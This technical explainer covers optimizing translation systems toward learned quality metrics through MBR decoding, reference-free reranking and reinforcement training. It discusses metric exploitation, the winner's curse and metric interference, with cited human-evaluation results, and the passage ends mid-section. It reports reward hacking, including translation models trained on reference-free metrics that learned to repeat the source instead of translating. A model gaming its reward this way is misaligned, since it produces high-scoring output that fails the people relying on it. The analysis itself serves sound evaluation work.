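# Making learned text metrics safer to optimize: ensembles, regularization and hardened training

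## How text is optimized toward a learned metric, and why scores can mislead

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a piece of generated text. Most work on such metrics concerns machine translation, where the best-known examples are COMET, BLEURT and MetricX. Researchers built them to compare translation systems without paying for a human evaluation each time, and later used them to improve the translations themselves. A system can generate many translations of a sentence and output the one with the highest score, or its developers can use the scores to train it to produce higher-scoring translations.

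Both practices often improve translations. They also change the metric's task, because it must now score text from a process that searches for high scores. This can lead to exploitation, where the optimized metric's score rises but quality as people judge it does not.

### How a metric learns from human ratings

Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF are lexical, meaning they count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. A good paraphrase therefore scores badly. Learned metrics instead predict a translation's quality. They are trained largely on human ratings of competing systems, which WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has collected for years.

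The ratings come in two main kinds, both described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Google trained MetricX-25. In direct assessment, a rater gives the whole translation a number from 0 to 100. Most of these raters are not experts, and their scores cover nearly 50 language pairs. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator instead marks each error and assigns it a category and a severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with one major mistranslation and two minor grammar errors scores 7, and a lower total is better. MQM ratings are more detailed but scarcer, and MetricX-25 had them for only seven language pairs.

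Juraska and colleagues started from Gemma 3, a general language model with 12 billion parameters, and added an output layer that produces a single number. They first tuned the network on direct assessments, then on a mixture of these and MQM scores. In both stages they added a small share of artificial bad translations, because the WMT data contain too few examples of some kinds of failure, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. A metric of this type is trained mostly on translations submitted by competing systems, and its scores are least trustworthy on text unlike those translations.

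Metrics also differ in their inputs. A reference-based metric compares the candidate translation with a human reference. BLEURT takes only those two texts, while the standard COMET model also takes the source sentence. A reference-free, or quality-estimation (QE), metric takes only the source and the candidate. MetricX-25 can work with or without a reference. A reference gives the network a second statement of what the sentence should mean, but a text that still needs translating has no reference, so methods that select translations in daily use must work without one.

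Learned metrics no longer perform best. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models prompted to act as judges were best at ranking whole systems, while simple reference-based measures such as chrF were best on individual segments. In the WMT26 results reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash had an average agreement of 0.830 with human raters, compared with 0.746 for chrF and 0.736 for the 2022 version of COMET. Developers still optimize toward learned metrics, and two of the 2026 projects described below used MetricX-24 as a training signal.

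### Selecting the best candidate

The base model is the text-generating model before any optimization toward the metric. It usually decodes with beam search, which looks for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. But probability is a poor guide to quality. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021) cites earlier findings that a translation model's most probable output is often too short, or even empty. This is why one might instead draw a set of different translations from the model, called the candidate pool, and choose among them by some other standard.

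QE reranking, the simplest way to choose among candidates, scores each one once with a reference-free metric and outputs the one with the best score. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) used this method on a large scale to make training data. For each source text, the team drew 128 translations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the one with the best reference-free MetricX-24 score.

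Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR decoding, makes a reference-based metric usable where no reference exists. Other samples from the same model stand in for the human translation, and each such stand-in is a pseudo-reference. The system compares every candidate with every pseudo-reference and outputs the candidate with the highest average score:

$$
\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u(h, r)
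$$

Here $C$ is the candidate pool, $R$ is the set of pseudo-references, and $u$ is the utility metric, which the procedure maximizes. COMET also takes the source sentence $x$ as input, so the utility becomes $u(x, h, r)$.

Ideally, one would pick the translation with the highest expected score against all the translations a human might write. The average approximates that expected score. Since nobody knows the distribution of human translations, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) explains, the model's own distribution is used instead and approximated with a finite sample. The winner is then the candidate closest on average, by the utility metric, to the other translations the model is likely to produce.

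Usually one set of samples serves as both $C$ and $R$. In an invented example with three samples, the German source is "Der Zug nach Ulm fährt heute erst um 16 Uhr ab", which means that today's train to Ulm will not leave until 4 p.m. Each row of the table gives one candidate's scores, from 0 to 100, with each sample in turn as the pseudo-reference.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
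|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train to Ulm departs today only at 4 p.m." | 98 | 80 | 77 | 85 |
| B: "Today's train to Ulm doesn't leave until 6 p.m." | 86 | 98 | 83 | 89 |
| C: "The Ulm train today leaves first at 4 p.m." | 76 | 78 | 98 | 84 |

A's average score is (98 + 80 + 77) / 3 = 85. B has the highest average, 89, so the system outputs B. B is the most natural English of the three, but a traveller who relies on it will miss the train.

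Two of the three samples have the right hour, but B, which has the wrong one, loses only if the metric deducts enough for the error. Suppose the metric deducted a further $p$ points whenever the candidate and pseudo-reference gave different hours. B would lose those points in two of its three comparisons and A in one, so B's average would drop by $2p/3$ and A's by $p/3$. A overtakes B once $p$ is larger than 12. Below that, B still wins, even though most of the samples have the right hour. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found the same problem with COMET. Translations with wrong numbers and names won although most of the samples had them right.

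Filling in the table took nine calls to the metric, whereas QE reranking would have taken three. In general, MBR decoding over $N$ samples needs $N^2$ calls, so a single sentence needs 164,025 calls at 405 samples, the largest pool on which Eikema and Aziz ran the full comparison.

### Training on the score

Selection leaves the base model as it was and pays for the search again with every sentence. The alternative is to change the model so that its ordinary output scores well. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, write the goal as

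$$
\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]
$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the translation model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ the source, $y$ a translation sampled from the model and $R$ the reward, which comes wholly or partly from a metric. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, draws eight translations of each source sentence and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then adjusts the parameters so that translations above the average become more probable and those below it less so. Over many steps, small preferences in the metric accumulate in the model.

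This makes training the more dangerous of the two routes. A selection rule can only choose among texts the base model already produces. If one sample in a thousand contains an error the metric overlooks, most pools of 100 will not contain it. Training can turn the same rare error into the model's normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues observed this when models trained on reference-free metrics alone came to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

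### Quality and error in a score

It helps to write the score of a candidate as a sum,

$$
s(y) = q(y) + e(y)
$$

where $q(y)$ is the rating that careful human raters would give, expressed on the metric's scale, and $e(y)$ is the metric's error. Say that raters would put the three Ulm translations at 84, 60 and 78. A's score of 85 is then 84 of quality and 1 of error, C's 84 is 78 and 6, and B's 89 is 60 and 29. B won on its error.

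A candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and the metric's error, so a candidate can come out on top through high quality, an error in its favor or some of each. Winners therefore tend to have larger errors in their favor than the pool they came from, even if the metric is right on average. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a 2006 example from Smith and Winkler, in which three options are all truly worth zero and an unbiased estimate of each has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

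Real candidates do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, treats the simplest version, in which the score equals the true value plus independent noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the share of a candidate's lead that one can expect to be real is

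$$
\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}
$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement in the score of the best of $K$ candidates as $(1 - \lambda)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$, plus any error shared by the whole pool. Here $\lambda$ is the expected share of the winner's lead over the pool's average that reflects quality, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three draws and grows with $K$. For example, with three candidates, a standard deviation of 4 points and $\lambda = 0.5$, the winner should score about 3.4 points above the pool's average, and about 1.7 of those points are error.

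Under the same assumptions, $\lambda$ equals the squared correlation between score and quality. In the WMT26 results, differences in COMET score between translations correlated at 0.61 with differences in human ratings, which would put $\lambda$ at roughly 0.37. Noise in the human ratings lowers the correlation, so the true value may be higher. But samples from one model probably differ less in quality than the outputs of competing systems do, and a narrower spread in $q$ makes $\lambda$ smaller.

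Independent noise inflates the score, but it cannot explain a fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that if noise were the only problem, true reward would still rise whenever measured reward did, only more slowly. In its experiments, true reward started to fall, so there must also be another cause. In translation, an obvious candidate is the blind spot, a kind of error that the metric regularly penalizes too little. The metric's error then depends on the text. It inflates the scores of a recognizable class of outputs, such as fluent sentences with a wrong number, and a search for high scores moves toward that class.

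Optimization also uses the metric under conditions it wasn't designed for. Freitag and colleagues warn that a translation found by maximizing a metric may not resemble the translations used to validate that metric. Amrhein and Sennrich add that random samples are often worse than beam-search output and contain errors rarely found in the metric's training data. They also note that no metric in their study had been trained to use another machine translation as the reference.

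Optimizing toward a learned metric can still improve translation quality. In English-to-German tests, Freitag and colleagues applied MBR decoding with BLEURT to pools of 1,000 samples. Compared with beam search, this raised the BLEURT score from 71.6 to 79.0 and lowered the MQM error score, assigned by professional translators, from 2.03 to 1.66. But a human translation of the same texts had a lower BLEURT score than the MBR output, 75.6, even though its MQM error score was only 0.39, less than a quarter as high.

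Later results are less favourable. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared selection with a single metric to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Selection greatly improved automatic scores but not human ratings. They suspect that it favours fluent but inaccurate candidates, as in the Ulm case. Results were mixed for TranslateGemma, which Google trained against several rewards at once. Human raters confirmed the improvement for seven of ten language pairs, but found essentially no improvement for the two into German and worse translations from Japanese to English.

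### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can intervene at seven points.

- The selection rule decides whether a candidate must agree with the model's other samples, as in MBR decoding, or only needs one high reference-free score.
- The candidate pool, through its size and the way of sampling it, determines how many flattering errors are available to win.
- A combination of metrics reduces the error term to the extent that the metrics make different mistakes.
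- An anchor to the base model, either its own likelihood or a penalty for drifting away from its output distribution, holds the search near text that the model would plausibly have written anyway.
- The treatment of doubt can lower a candidate's score where the metric's estimate is uncertain or unstable.
- Explicit checks can catch the wrong language, an implausible length or missing content without relying on the metric at all.
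- Metric training can shrink a blind spot at its source, by adding deliberately damaged texts with bad scores to the data from which the metric learns.

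## Measuring exploitation before and after a safeguard is added

A safeguard should remove the part of a score gain that comes from exploiting the metric and keep the part that comes from better translation. To test this, a developer can translate the same source texts with the same base model in three ways: without optimization, with optimization toward the metric, and with optimization plus the safeguard. The unoptimized translations are needed because a safeguard can also reduce exploitation by undoing the optimization. A safeguard that always returned the base model's ordinary translation, for example, would eliminate the exploitation along with any real improvement.

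### What to record

The developer records four things for each version.

1. The score on the utility metric. Its rise confirms that the selection or training worked, and shows how hard it pushed. It can't separate quality from error. A smaller rise once the safeguard is in place is no bad sign in itself, since false gains ought to disappear.
2. Scores on off-target metrics, at least one of them from another family, such as chrF where the utility metric is neural. If the metrics move in opposite directions, at least one of them is wrong, but the scores alone don't reveal which. If they move together, that is weaker evidence of quality than it looks.
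3. Counts of specific errors, such as wrong numbers, untranslated passages, repetition or output in the wrong language. A program can count many of these over a whole test set, and a count points to a cause in a way that an average score can't. But it covers only the errors that somebody thought to look for, and Liu and colleagues found MetricX failures of many different kinds.
4. Human MQM ratings on a sample. Only these measure exploitation directly. They also show which kinds of error grew or shrank. They are expensive, which keeps samples small and differences between versions uncertain.

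In the notation of the previous section, optimization changes the score by $\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta e$. The utility metric gives $\Delta s$, the raters estimate $\Delta q$, and the safeguard is supposed to shrink $\Delta e$. Most metrics don't share a scale with human ratings, so researchers often make a cruder comparison and check whether raters scored the safeguarded version better than both of the others.

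Off-target metrics also have to be kept out of development, because a developer who adjusts a safeguard until BLEURT improves has made BLEURT part of the objective. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a workable arrangement. It used one QE metric for all selection and excluded that metric from the evaluation, which relied on five other automatic metrics and, for English to Japanese, human raters.

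### A single utility metric, checked by human raters

Kovacs and colleagues (2024) showed how far these measurements can diverge. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with 17 different metrics, one at a time. They used the 12 reference-based metrics for MBR decoding and the five reference-free metrics for QE reranking, with greedy decoding as the baseline. They then scored each set of selected translations with the other metrics as well as the one used to select it, on 14 language pairs.

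Human raters scored translations for six of those pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hindi, Hausa, Malayalam and Swahili. Each pair had 400 source segments. One rater scored all the translations of a segment, so a strict or lenient rater affected every system alike. MQM totals could range from 0 to 25.

The table compares greedy decoding with MBR decoding that optimizes for MetricX. XCOMET and CometKiwi are related to COMET, and CometKiwi works without a reference. The automatic scores are averages over all 14 pairs, and the human score is an average over six.

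| Measure | Better when | Greedy | MBR with MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (utility metric) | lower | 1.58 | 0.656 |
| MetricX-QE | lower | 1.16 | 0.557 |
| XCOMET-XXL | higher | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | higher | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| COMET22 | higher | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| BLEURT | higher | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| chrF | higher | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| BLEU | higher | 26.4 | 18.1 |
| Human MQM | lower | 1.52 | 1.59 |

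MetricX uses the same 0-to-25 error scale as MQM, so its row is roughly comparable with the human one. The selection cut the MetricX error score by more than half. Practically all of that gain was exploitation, because the raters' error total rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount.

A developer who had checked the result with another neural metric would probably have missed this, because six of the eight others also improved. QE reranking with MetricX-QE was a worse case. XCOMET and CometKiwi scores also rose, but raters scored the translations 1.77, significantly worse than greedy output.

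The lexical metrics erred in the other direction. BLEU fell by nearly a third and chrF by almost 7 points, which suggests serious damage, but the raters found little change overall. Lexical metrics depend entirely on the references, which were a poor standard here. Raters gave them 1.80, worse than greedy decoding. A fall in chrF is a good reason to look at the translations, but it doesn't measure how much worse they are.

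The error categories are more informative than the totals. With MetricX, accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 0.98 points per segment, while errors of style, terminology and local convention fell from 0.43 to 0.30 and fluency errors hardly changed. The average also combines language pairs with different results. The total rose from 2.56 to 3.15 for Chinese to English, a significant deterioration, but fell from 0.95 to 0.70 for English to Hindi, a change that was not significant.

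The other single metrics did no better. Raters compared eight of them with greedy decoding, in 24 combinations of metric and language pair. None was significantly better than greedy decoding, and six were significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24, in either direction. Only ensembles of several metrics beat greedy decoding (described in a later section).

In one Chinese passage, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. The rater gave this translation 10 points for accuracy errors and gave the greedy translation none. But MetricX scored it better than the greedy translation (0.259 against 0.659, where lower is better), and XCOMET-XXL gave it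 a perfect 1.000. CometKiwi and COMET22 both scored it worse than the greedy translation. A second neural metric can therefore catch this kind of error, but whether it does depends on which metric the developer chooses.

### Why the gains vanished

Earlier studies, including the English-to-German test by Freitag and colleagues, had found that raters preferred MBR output. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that their result differs because base models have changed. Older models wrote clumsily, so choosing translations with a metric that rewarded fluency could improve them a lot. Gemini's greedy translations had only 0.29 points of fluency errors per segment, so MBR could do little to improve fluency but still reduced accuracy. This explanation fits the error categories, but the study used only one base model. Repeating the study with weaker and stronger models would test the explanation.

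They also point out that MetricX, when used for MBR decoding, is given only the candidate and the pseudo-references. If many of the samples contain the same fluent invention, they raise one another's scores, and the metric has no source sentence to check them against. This can't fully explain the accuracy errors, since MetricX-QE is given the source and its output had even more of them.

The evidence gave little support to two other explanations. The test data included speech transcripts and social media posts, which are rare in the metrics' training data, but the results showed no clear pattern by type of text. A better choice of metric also seems unlikely to help, since most of the metrics not tested as selectors correlated less well with the raters' scores than MetricX and XCOMET-XXL did. Those correlations are only a rough guide, though, because Kovacs and colleagues computed them on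 translations that had already been selected.

The study is also limited to one prompt, one sampling method and one pool size, and to translating segments rather than whole documents. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. Each translation had only one rater, so it is unknown how far a second rater would have agreed.

Agreement between raters can be poor. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation between raters who scored the same texts ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic, and was 0.23 for English to Chinese. These raters marked errors and then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100. A researcher who reread some of the Serbian annotations found that raters had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors.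 Detecting a small effect from a safeguard therefore requires many segments, preferably with two raters on each.

Kovacs and colleagues have published their data, with one file for each language pair. A developer can run a new automatic check on those translations and see whether its results match the raters' judgments.

### Metric interference

There is a general reason why a second neural metric is a weak check. Write its score as $q + e'$, with its own error $e'$. Under the normal-distribution assumptions of the previous section, and if its errors are unrelated to quality, selection with the utility metric raises the second metric's error by

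$$
\mathbb{E}[\Delta e'] = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{e'}}{\sigma_e}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta e]
$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two metrics' errors and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error named in its subscript. Suppose the winner owes 2 points to error on the utility metric, the errors are equally spread, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The second metric then rises by 1 point although quality hasn't changed at all. Only a metric with unrelated errors would be unaffected.

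Neural metrics probably make related errors, since developers train most of them on similar data with similar architectures. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the resulting problem metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same or related metrics to both tune and evaluate a system. Interference is direct when a metric is used to pick the output, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when the metric has influenced the model's parameters through training or through filtering of the training data.

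To isolate the effect, Pombal and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, in two ways. One was to replace it with the 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that didn't depend on any metric. The other was to keep the small model and apply MBR decoding with COMET to 20 candidates. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of English-to-Chinese segments with the larger model, compared with about 63% with MBR decoding. With MBR decoding, COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third of segments. Using BLEURT to select translations instead shifted COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly.

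This confirms the 2024 result with a different model and also shows that the distortion occurs in a minority of segments, which an average over the test set hides. So it makes sense to compare metrics segment by segment and to send raters the segments where the utility metric rose and chrF fell. Raters also need a random sample, because the suspicious segments alone would make average quality look much worse than it is.

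Language models acting as judges have the same weakness. Pombal and colleagues used two such judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, as utility metrics. Using either one raised the score it gave but lowered the scores from metrics built for translation.

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the distorted score with a method called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET from other metrics, using translations that no metric has influenced, then replaces the optimized system's COMET score with its prediction. On WMT24 data, they measured how well each metric's ranking of systems, and its confidence in that ranking, matched the human evaluation. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and plain COMET 0.8277 on pairs of systems that included one using MBR decoding with COMET. Among the strongest systems, MintAdjust led by slightly more, 0.685 to 0.678. MetricX and XCOMET did slightly worse than COMET in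 both comparisons, so switching to either would not have helped. A version of MintAdjust built only from reference-based metrics reached 0.851, but they found that combination by comparing several on the same test data.

WMT25 was a harder test because its automatic ranking combined five metrics: two language-model judges, two trained metrics that use references, and one QE metric. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and Shy-hunyuan-MT placed considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its training may be responsible, since the rewards came from XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge. Both are closely related to metrics among the five. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two rewards and a third for terminology, which XCOMET can miss. It also mentions that models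 tended to produce repetitive text late in training, which a simple count would detect.

WMT25 compares different systems, so it can't show how good Shy-hunyuan-MT would have been without those rewards. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the constrained category, where the large commercial models don't compete. For English to Chinese, raters put it ahead of Gemini.

An error count can reveal failures that automatic scores miss. In Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score, but raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that QE metrics probably wouldn't detect. Optimization alone doesn't explain the failure, because some systems with much lower automatic scores did just as badly with the raters. But counting outputs in the wrong variety of Arabic would have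 revealed it whatever the cause.

Such counts also need checking. The WMT25 organizers ran a language identifier on all outputs, and it misidentified much of the Latin-script Serbian as Croatian or Bosnian. When they converted the same text to Cyrillic, it identified the language correctly.

The organizers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic scores might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding. For the following year, WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking and that human raters would evaluate every submission except obviously broken ones.

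## Choosing between MBR decoding and reference-free reranking

MBR decoding and QE reranking both choose one translation from a pool of candidates. MBR decoding compares each candidate with the model's other samples, while QE reranking compares it only with the source sentence. They therefore tend to make different mistakes, and which one is safer depends largely on whether the base model or the QE metric is more likely to be wrong.

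### How each rule goes wrong

In an invented example, a model samples four translations for each of two German sentences. The first, "Der Flug fällt eventuell aus", means that the flight may be cancelled, but three of the four samples translate *eventuell* as the similar-looking "eventually". The second, "Die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen einnehmen", is an instruction not to take the tablets before eating. Three samples are correct, and one leaves out the "not".

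Suppose the utility metric scores a candidate 100 against itself, 90 against a sample with the same meaning and 70 against a sample with a different meaning. Suppose also that the QE metric penalizes the mistranslation of *eventuell* but not the missing negation, and scores the shorter sentence slightly higher.

| Candidates | Correct? | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight will eventually be cancelled (three samples) | no | 87.5 | 80 |
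| Flight may be cancelled (one sample) | yes | 77.5 | 88 |
| Do not take the tablets before eating (three samples) | yes | 87.5 | 86 |
| Take the tablets before eating (one sample) | no | 77.5 | 90 |

MBR decoding gets the tablets sentence right and the flight sentence wrong, and QE reranking does the reverse. The MBR averages are the same for both sentences because they depend only on how many samples agree, not on whether the majority is right.

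More generally, let $m$ be the share of samples with the correct meaning and $g$ the number of points the utility metric deducts when the candidate and the pseudo-reference differ in meaning. A correct candidate loses $(1-m)g$ points on average and a wrong one loses $mg$. If the wrong candidate also gains $b$ points for something else, such as more natural phrasing, the correct candidate leads by

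$$
(2m - 1)\,g - b
$$

In the Ulm example, $m$ was 2/3 and $b$ was 4, so the correct translation won only if $g$ was larger than 12. When fewer than half of the samples are correct, $2m-1$ is negative, so a metric that is better at detecting differences in meaning, and therefore has a larger $g$, gives the wrong translation a bigger lead.

MBR decoding is unlikely to select an isolated error. If only one sample in a hundred has the wrong meaning, that sample needs a bonus of nearly $g$ to be selected. QE reranking selects an error whenever the metric scores it highest, however rare the error is. If each sample has a 1% chance of containing an error that the QE metric scores above every correct translation, a pool of 128 contains at least one such sample 72% of the time, and QE reranking will select one.

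Reranking did better than MBR decoding on the Chinese passage about the unshipped order, where MBR decoding with MetricX chose a translation that added a stock shortage that isn't in the source. Kovacs and colleagues also ran QE reranking on the passage with MetricX-QE and CometKiwi23-XXL, and the rater found no errors in either result. Access to the source can't fully explain the difference, because XCOMET can also take the source as input, and MBR decoding with XCOMET-XXL chose the same wrong translation.

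The case also shows how rough the ratings are. The same rater gave no error points to CometKiwi's choice, in which the order "was not ready yet", but gave 5 error points for accuracy to another system's translation, in which it "is not yet ready".

### What human raters found

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) used human ratings to compare MBR decoding with reference-free reranking on four datasets. It used COMET as the utility metric for MBR decoding and COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET, for reranking. Raters scored the translations from 1 to 5, where 5 is perfect. The "tuned reranking" column shows results for reranking by a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the model's log-likelihood, with the weights chosen to maximize COMET on separate data.

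| Dataset | Beam search | QE reranking | MBR decoding | Tuned reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, large model | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.27 | 4.33 |
| English to Russian, large model | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.66 | 3.65 |
| English to German, small model | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 3.90 |
| English to French, small model | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

QE reranking raised COMET scores on all four datasets, but raters scored it below MBR decoding on every one and never above beam search. In a more detailed error annotation of the Russian output, QE reranking had 80 critical errors, compared with 49 for beam search and 40 for MBR decoding. For German, QE reranking had 204 major errors and MBR decoding had 161, compared with 139 for beam search.

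But the comparison was uneven, because Fernandes and colleagues gave the rerankers 200 candidates and MBR decoding, which takes so much computation, only 50. QE reranking therefore had four times as many chances to pick a flawed translation that its metric scored too highly. Tuned reranking also had 200 candidates and did about as well as MBR decoding or better, which suggests that the problem was relying on one reference-free score.

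In the 2024 human study, Kovacs and colleagues tested both rules on pools of the same size from a much stronger base model. They used three matched pairs of metrics: MetricX and MetricX-QE, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, and AfriCOMET and AfriCOMET-QE, the versions of COMET for African languages. In the table, MBR decoding uses the first metric of each pair and QE reranking uses the second. Figures are MQM error points per segment, so lower is better. Errors in style, terminology and local convention make up the rest of each total.

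| Metric pair and languages | Greedy total | MBR total | QE total | MBR accuracy | QE accuracy | MBR fluency | QE fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX, all six pairs | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| MetricX, English to German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| MetricX, Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.57 | 2.54 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| MetricX, English to Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
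| MetricX, English to Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| MetricX, English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| MetricX, English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| XCOMET/CometKiwi, English to German | 2.22 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| XCOMET/CometKiwi, Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.44 | 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
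| AfriCOMET, English to Swahili | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| AfriCOMET, English to Hausa | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

MetricX with MBR decoding did better overall than MetricX-QE with reranking, but almost all of the difference comes from Malayalam. The simple average over the other five language pairs is 1.68 for MBR decoding and 1.69 for reranking. Each method had the lower total in five of the ten comparisons in the table.

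MBR decoding was never worse than reranking by more than 0.13 points, but reranking was worse than MBR decoding by 0.90 points for Malayalam, 0.47 for Swahili with AfriCOMET and 0.39 for Hindi. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if reranking sometimes lets through a severe error that agreement among samples would have excluded. However, Kovacs and colleagues tested each system for significance only against greedy decoding, so the study doesn't establish that either rule beats the other. Against greedy decoding, reranking was significantly worse in three of the ten cases and MBR decoding in two.

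Using a metric that takes the source sentence as input did not consistently protect against accuracy errors. CometKiwi's choices had fewer accuracy errors than XCOMET's in both language pairs, though more fluency errors. With AfriCOMET, reranking produced more accuracy errors in both languages. With MetricX, it produced fewer in three languages and more in the other three.

The type of text was no clear guide to which method to choose either. On German speech transcripts, reranking had fewer errors than MBR decoding with both metric pairs (2.60 against 3.37 with MetricX, and 3.83 against 5.43 with XCOMET and CometKiwi). On German social media posts, MBR decoding had fewer errors with both pairs. These are small subsets of 400 segments, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

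### Agreement with other translations as a measure of quality

MBR decoding assumes that a good translation resembles what a good translation system would produce. *Quality Estimation using Minimum Bayes Risk* (2023) tested that assumption by turning the MBR score into a QE metric. To grade a translation from any system, Naskar, Deutsch and Freitag sampled 256 pseudo-references from Google's translation model, scored the translation against each one with MetricX and averaged the scores.

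They compared the result with human MQM ratings from WMT 2022. The first two columns give the percentage of same-segment translation pairs that the metric and the raters ranked the same way. The last two give the linear correlation between metric scores and human scores across all segments.

| Metric | Agreement, English to German | Agreement, Chinese to English | Correlation, English to German | Correlation, Chinese to English |
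|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX with pseudo-references | 59.8% | 53.1% | 0.490 | 0.452 |
| CometKiwi | 57.2% | 50.9% | 0.432 | 0.509 |
| MetricX with a human reference | 60.5% | 54.4% | 0.549 | 0.581 |

The pseudo-references were better than CometKiwi on three of the four measures and nearly as good as a human reference at ordering translations of the same segment, which is what matters for selection. Kovacs and colleagues found similar results when they correlated metric scores with raters' scores on translations that had already been selected. MetricX with pseudo-references had a higher rank correlation than MetricX-QE in five of the six language pairs, and XCOMET-XXL had a higher correlation than CometKiwi23-XXL in all six. The gaps were small. In Hindi, for example, the MetricX correlations were 0.097 and 0.065.

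Naskar and colleagues note that their metric can fail if the pseudo-references differ from what human translators would write, or if the utility metric is biased. They argue that the system supplying the pseudo-references should be better than the systems being evaluated. Ordinary MBR decoding can't meet this condition, because it uses the same model's samples as both candidates and pseudo-references.

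Adding more pseudo-references doesn't solve this. When Naskar and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 256, agreement with raters for English to German stayed at about 60%. A larger sample reduces random variation, but a model that mistranslates *eventuell* three times out of four will still do so at the same rate.

Pseudo-references from a different model might help, since two models are less likely to share a mistake. Naskar and colleagues used such a model to grade translations from other systems. They did not test whether it improves the choice among one model's own samples, so a developer who tries this would need raters to check the result.

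### Averaging over several versions of the source

QE reranking can also borrow the averaging from MBR decoding without borrowing the pseudo-references. Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Source*, call this source-based MBR decoding. A paraphrasing model rewrites the source sentence in several ways, and the QE metric scores each candidate against every version:

$$
\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x' \in X} u(x', h)
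$$

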